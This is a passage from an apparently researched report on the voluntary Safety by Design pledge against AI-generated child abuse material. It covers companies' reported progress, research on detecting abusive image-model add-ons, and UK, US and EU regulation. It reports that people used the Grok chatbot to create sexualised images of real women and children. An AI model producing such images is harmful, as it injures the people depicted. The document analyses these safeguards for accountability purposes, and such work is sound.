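By 2026 Kale and colleagues had set out 15 open problems, five for each stage of a model's life. They argue that standard safety research assumes access to harmful examples and freedom to test, both of which the law rightly restricts here. Offenders also adapt to safeguards, and the work can traumatise researchers. If a model card discloses missing safeguards, offenders can use it to decide which model to choose. Kale and colleagues also consider the objection that companies mainly need to apply existing methods more consistently. That seems right for some measures, such as refusing to host known 2c models, but it doesn't remove the restrictions on testing.

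Suriyakumar and colleagues, a team from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, made progress on that problem in April 2026. They studied LoRAs, small add-on files that specialise an image model for a subject or style. Their method, Gaussian probing, feeds random noise into the model with the add-on installed and records its internal activity as it processes the noise. It uses no prompt and never turns the result into a picture. The average response is

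Φ(Δ) = (1/m) × [H(Δ, ν₁) + … + H(Δ, νₘ)]

where Δ is the add-on, each ν is one of m random inputs, and H is the internal activity averaged over the processing steps. A simple classifier then learns which patterns of activity go with add-ons that people made for abuse.

The researchers tested the method on three base models, using real abusive add-ons that remained with authorised organisations. It identified every add-on, but the samples were small, at 18, 34 and 74. A method that misses 15% of add-ons would still identify all 18 about one time in twenty, and one that misses 4% would identify all 74 about as often.

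False alarms could be the bigger practical difficulty. The method wrongly flagged under 1% of ordinary add-ons for two base models and 4.2% for the third. Users of one hub train hundreds of thousands of add-ons a month, and every 100,000 harmless ones would produce fewer than 1,000 false alarms for the first two base models and about 4,200 for the third. Reviewers could not legally settle a doubtful case by generating an image. The method is also designed to detect only add-ons trained directly on abuse material, so it can help a host find category 2c but not decide whether an ordinary model belongs in 1, 2a or 2b.

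In July 2026, Africa and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute described a method that checks an add-on without running the model. It extracts the strongest direction of change from each part of the add-on's weights and classifies the result. They used only harmless add-ons and tested whether the weights revealed the age group of the people in the training pictures. The method scored 0.993, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Weights can therefore reveal a subject, but an add-on for illustrating children's books would presumably look child-related too, and the researchers have not yet shown that the method can recognise abuse.

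Such evidence may eventually matter in court too. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) considers a case in which police find a suspicious model on a hard drive and must prove that someone specialised it to make CSAM.

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a model built or adapted to create child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. It also lets ministers authorise organisations to test AI systems and gives them a defence, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026). A memorandum on the bill, published by the UK Parliament, argued that without testing, developers can't tell when their safeguards fail. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson said in a November 2025 letter that the testing power would also cover grooming advice, extreme pornography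 and intimate images shared without consent. The government planned an expert group to prevent leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing, PublicTechnology reported in *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025).

The testing defence depends on ministers making regulations and choosing who may test. Only some parts of the Act took effect on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), and the new offence was not yet in force in August. In the United States, Kale and colleagues were still calling in July for a legal way for vetted institutions to run such tests.

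## What the signatories did, April 2024 to late 2026

Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended that the signatories report their progress every three months, according to the first *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2024). Only three companies agreed: Civitai, Metaphysic (which makes AI video for film studios) and Invoke (which runs an image-generation service). The other eight chose to report once a year. Their first report came out on 21 October 2025, so for the first 18 months the public could follow the progress of only three of the smaller signatories.

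For each round, Thorn sent out a survey and sometimes followed up with an interview. For the annual report, *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), companies could instead link to their existing transparency reports. Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI only provided links, while Anthropic and Google also answered the survey. Thorn identified gaps between promises and actions only for companies that agreed to the analysis, and it published such findings for four: Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral AI. The lack of listed gaps for Meta or OpenAI therefore doesn't mean that Thorn found none. The companies supplied all the data, and Thorn did not verify it.

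### Civitai's record

Civitai is the most informative case because it is a model hub and published the most numbers. In July 2024 it reported only that it had sent NCMEC 72 reports in the first half of the year. Three months later it supplied more figures but had added no safeguards because other work had taken priority, according to Portnoff's second *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (2024). The third quarterly report, *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025), and the annual report updated those figures. Except where marked, the figures are running totals since April 2024.

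| | October 2024 | January 2025 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive prompts detected | over 120,000 | 252,511 | 338,292 |
| Warnings shown to users | over 120,000 | 1,262,555 | 1,691,460 |
| Models optimised for AIG-CSAM removed | 5 to 10 a month | 183 | 258 |
| Uploads of such models blocked | over 400 | not available | 380 |
| AIG-CSAM detected in its generator's output | over 100 | 178 | 191 |

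Civitai had also banned 17,436 accounts by January 2025, according to Thorn (2025), and 21,842 by April.

In January the detected prompts made up 0.027% of all requests, which implies about 935 million requests in nine months. Civitai reported a case to NCMEC only after a reviewer confirmed that the generated image was AIG-CSAM, so a quarter of a million prompts led to 178 reports. By contrast, Invoke had flagged 3,302 prompts by April 2025 and sent NCMEC the same number of reports, even though it said its filter erred towards false positives. A service with more reports therefore doesn't necessarily have more abuse. Invoke's total had also jumped from 73 in October to 2,822 in January, and over the same period it replaced an outside monitoring tool with its own.

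Two rows in the table look odd, and an auditor would have asked about both. The number of blocked uploads is a running total, so it should not have fallen. Civitai had said in January that it was updating its tracking, which may explain the drop. The number of warnings is exactly five times the number of prompts in both January and April. Civitai explained that it warns users before it has established that a prompt is abusive, which would explain why warnings outnumber prompts. But two real counts would be unlikely to keep that exact ratio, so Civitai probably estimated the warnings.

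Civitai closed some of the gaps that Thorn had pointed out in July 2024. At that time, it did not scan images generated on its servers or search its collection for copies of models it had removed. It banned "nudifying" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, only if they were advertised for use on real people. By January 2025, it reported scanning outputs, running a daily search for copies of removed models and banning all nudifying tools. By its own account, the scanning models were only 75% to 80% accurate, and moderators still looked for nudifying tools by hand.

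Civitai made much less progress on assessing models before hosting them, which matters most for a hub. In July 2024 it hoped to have a trial system "later this year", and it gave the same timetable in January 2025 and in the annual report. The system would run each new model on isolated machines with fixed prompts, and a classifier would check the results. Civitai said it lacked the hardware, but US limits on testing might also have been an obstacle.

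Even with those limits, a hub can ask developers how they cleaned their training data, but Civitai had not added a child safety section to its model pages either. It worried that such a section would guide offenders to unsafe models. It could have reduced that risk by using developers' answers to decide which models to host, as the 2024 paper advised.

Two other gaps remained in April 2025. Civitai used small add-ons to suppress abusive concepts in models running on its own servers, but had not extended this protection to all downloadable models. These included versions of an older image model that researchers had confirmed could produce AIG-CSAM. Civitai also did not check uploads against verified lists of known CSAM, because it was seeking a licence for Microsoft's hashing software, as it had been in July 2024. By then it had found 74 instances of CSAM in datasets users had uploaded to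 train add-ons.

In May 2025 Civitai went further by banning content depicting real people, citing new laws and demands from payment companies. The ban covers models made to imitate a particular person, which offenders have used to target individual children. Payment companies could pressure Civitai by cutting off its income, which Thorn could not do with its reports.

Metaphysic moved slowly too. In July 2024 it planned to start regular red teaming in early 2025, but Thorn's October 2025 report still described this as a plan. The risk is lower at Metaphysic because only its staff can use its models.

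### Cleaning training data at the large companies

The annual report allows a comparison of the larger signatories on one duty, keeping abuse material out of training data.

| Company | What it reported | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Setting up hash matching; had begun filtering adult content out of images collected from the web | Hash matching not yet in place |
| Google | Hash matching and child safety classifiers, with filtering at several stages | No error rates or exact number of finds |
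| Meta | Filters datasets unless people have reviewed all of the data or the source platform screens for CSAM | Relies partly on platforms' public statements about their screening |
| Mistral AI | Its own classifiers remove all nudity; it also excludes certain websites | No error rates; can miss exploitative images without nudity |

Almost a year after signing, Anthropic was furthest behind. The immediate danger was smaller because its models did not generate images. It already used hash matching on users' uploads, which led to 859 reports to NCMEC. Google came closest to following the 2024 paper's recommendations. It was the only one of the four to say it had found CSAM in its training data, which it reported to NCMEC. This counts somewhat in Google's favour, because a company that finds nothing may have clean data or a weak filter.

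Mistral AI reported that it had audited 100% of its datasets, but Portnoff and Simpson noted that this referred to its adult-content filter, which may not recognise the distinctive features of CSAM. They listed no gap for Mistral AI on this duty, although they listed several on other duties. Removing all nudity also has the advantage of keeping adult sexual content separate from pictures of children. Neither Google nor Meta described a specific step to separate these two kinds of material.

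Mistral AI got its image generator from Black Forest Labs, which has not signed the principles. Mistral AI had not yet confirmed what Black Forest Labs did to prevent abuse.

None of the four has given an update through Thorn since then. On the previous timetable, a second annual report, for the year to April 2026, would have been due around October 2026, but it had not appeared by early December. Thorn has moved every company to annual reporting and says the reports cover those "who choose to participate".

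A link to a company's own report can leave important questions unanswered, as Amazon's case shows. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that NCMEC had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, most of them from Amazon, which had found suspected CSAM in training data from outside sources. Amazon did not disclose where the data came from, and NCMEC said it could do little with the reports. Amazon said it had deliberately set its detection threshold to flag too much rather than too little. The principles require companies to find and report such material, but police have little to investigate when a report doesn't identify the source. Amazon's reports also distort NCMEC's statistics, because the AI-related category includes material that companies found in training data as well as AI-generated images. The rise from 67,000 reports in 2024 is therefore a poor measure of how much AIG-CSAM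 offenders were making.

### Thorn's lessons from the first year

Thorn celebrated hundreds of thousands of blocked attempts, hundreds of removed models and millions of warnings in *Safety by Design* (2025), its summary of the year. Most of the published figures behind these totals come from Civitai, including its doubtful count of warnings. The figures can't establish Thorn's conclusion that the approach is effective when companies apply it rigorously, because nobody knows how many attempts succeeded or how many offenders switched to other tools.

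Thorn warned that a generic filter for adult content is a poor substitute for CSAM detection. Such a filter looks for nudity, but exploitative images may show clothed children in sexualised poses. Abuse material can also have other telling features, such as poor production quality and attempts to hide where it was made. The warning applies directly to the methods that Mistral AI and Anthropic described.

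For open-weight models, Thorn wanted developers to clean training data, test for misuse and let users report problems, just as they would for closed models. It also called for research into safeguards that still work after someone downloads and modifies a model. Almost no open-source releases included provenance tools. Misuse is also hard to track when people run the software themselves. Invoke, for example, can count abusive prompts on its hosted service but collects no data from its free software.

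Thorn called hosting and search "untapped chokepoints", because model hubs did not consistently check models before publishing them and search engines still led people to abusive tools. Some signatories had started to address these problems. OpenAI blocked web addresses on the Internet Watch Foundation's list from ChatGPT's search results and used its own lists to keep out nudifying sites. Google said it removed over a million addresses from its search index in 2024 because of CSAM, but that figure covers CSAM in general and doesn't measure how well Google removed nudifying tools.

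Thorn also found few safeguards against people using AI agents to automate sextortion or using coding models to build nudifying tools. The 2024 principles focused on models that generate content, and by late 2025 these newer uses had become much more important.

### Criticism of the pledge

The technology news site 404 Media called the pledge "woefully inadequate". The pledge's most obvious weakness is the lack of enforcement. No outsider audits the companies, and the only penalty for missing a commitment is criticism in a report. Even that pressure weakened when the annual report dropped the ratings, such as "not started", that the quarterly reports had given each company on every sub-principle.

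Thorn counted 11 signatories to the voluntary pledge in its report on 2025, the same number as in July 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI was not among them. In late December 2025 and January 2026, people used its Grok chatbot to make large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children from ordinary photographs, often posting them publicly on X. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and xAI restricted the feature in mid-January. Grok ran on xAI's own servers, so the company could have checked prompts and outputs. Signing the pledge would not have forced xAI to do so, but critics could have held the company to a specific promise.

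Another concern is that Thorn convened the companies, writes the reports on their progress and sells products that can help them comply. It also uses the pledge in its marketing. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a post on the website for its Safer software, promotes the framework alongside a link to get in touch about its products. In a 2026 sales sheet for AI companies, Thorn advertises that it "convened the world's top AI companies" to develop the principles. Its advice to use specialised CSAM detection could also bring it business.

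There is little sign that this conflict of interest distorted the findings. The case for specialised detection is sound whoever sells it, and the 2024 paper explicitly did not endorse the suppliers it listed. Mistral AI told Thorn that it had stopped using Safer to check uploaded images, and Portnoff and Simpson did not count that as a gap. They also published unflattering findings about Civitai, which had helped write the principles. A subtler risk is that Thorn needs companies to keep taking part, and some are its customers, including OpenAI, which reported using both Safer and Thorn's classifier. This dependence gives Thorn a reason to make the gap analysis optional, although companies might have refused to take part on stricter terms.

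Thorn's plan for accountability combines public reports to create pressure, technical standards that outside auditors could use, and advice to policymakers on what laws should require. Thorn also named independent evaluation among its lessons from the first year, so it accepts part of the criticism. The plan depends heavily on the standards and laws because the reports cannot force companies to act.

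### From a pledge towards rules

Thorn's main effort on standards is P3462, a draft recommended practice at the engineering association IEEE. It covers the development, deployment and maintenance of both open and closed generative models. IEEE approved the project in March 2024, a month before the companies signed the pledge, and the working group voted in September 2025 to send its draft to ballot. More than a year later, IEEE had not listed the document as approved. IEEE SA, the association's standards body, lists it as an active project, and IEEE SA's *Enabling Trustworthy Digital Experiences for Children* gives approval years for other documents, including one from 2026, but none for P3462.

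Approval would not make the text binding. IEEE uses "standard" for documents that set requirements and "recommended practice" for those that describe what organisations should do. Auditors could still use the text as an agreed checklist, and a government or large customer could make compliance a condition of a contract. Thorn has a strong influence here too, since the working group's chair, Michael Simpson, co-wrote the annual progress report.

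The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 100-4 in November 2024, after receiving advice from Thorn. AI 100-4 is a non-binding report that reviews technical ways to reduce the risks of synthetic content, including AIG-CSAM, though Thorn calls it a standard. In December 2025, Thorn (2025) announced a safety protocol that it had written with the UK's AI Security Institute. The protocol extends the earlier measures and addresses hosting services as well as developers.

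The EU has gone furthest towards binding rules. Its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. Thorn contributed to the code, and says its input helped secure requirements to document how companies remove CSAM from training data and to treat CSAM as a systemic risk. The second claim is slightly overstated. The code requires developers of the most capable models to assess four named risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, but lists CSAM only as an example of other risks they should consider.

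The code is voluntary, but the Act behind it is law, and the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Days earlier, OpenAI had set out how its safety and transparency work matched the code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026). Mistral AI had told Thorn in 2025 that it was waiting for final details of the Act before adding child safety information to its model cards and settling its approach to red teaming and provenance. The prospect of regulation may have delayed some voluntary measures, even if it leads to firmer ones later. The Act applies both to Meta, which signed Thorn's principles but refused to sign the EU code, and to xAI, which signed the code's safety chapter but not Thorn's principles.

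OpenAI's *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint* (2026), published on 8 April, proposed ways to strengthen US child protection policy and drew on feedback from NCMEC, Thorn and the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah. OpenAI would have to follow any resulting rules, so lawmakers have reason to compare its proposals with what independent experts want.

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a tool for detecting CSAM, along with guidance for developers, support for police investigators, and measures to interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* presents the release as part of a wider effort to coordinate between organisations. The release may give smaller developers another way to meet the principles. The tool may also compete with Thorn's detection software, which OpenAI was using in 2025.
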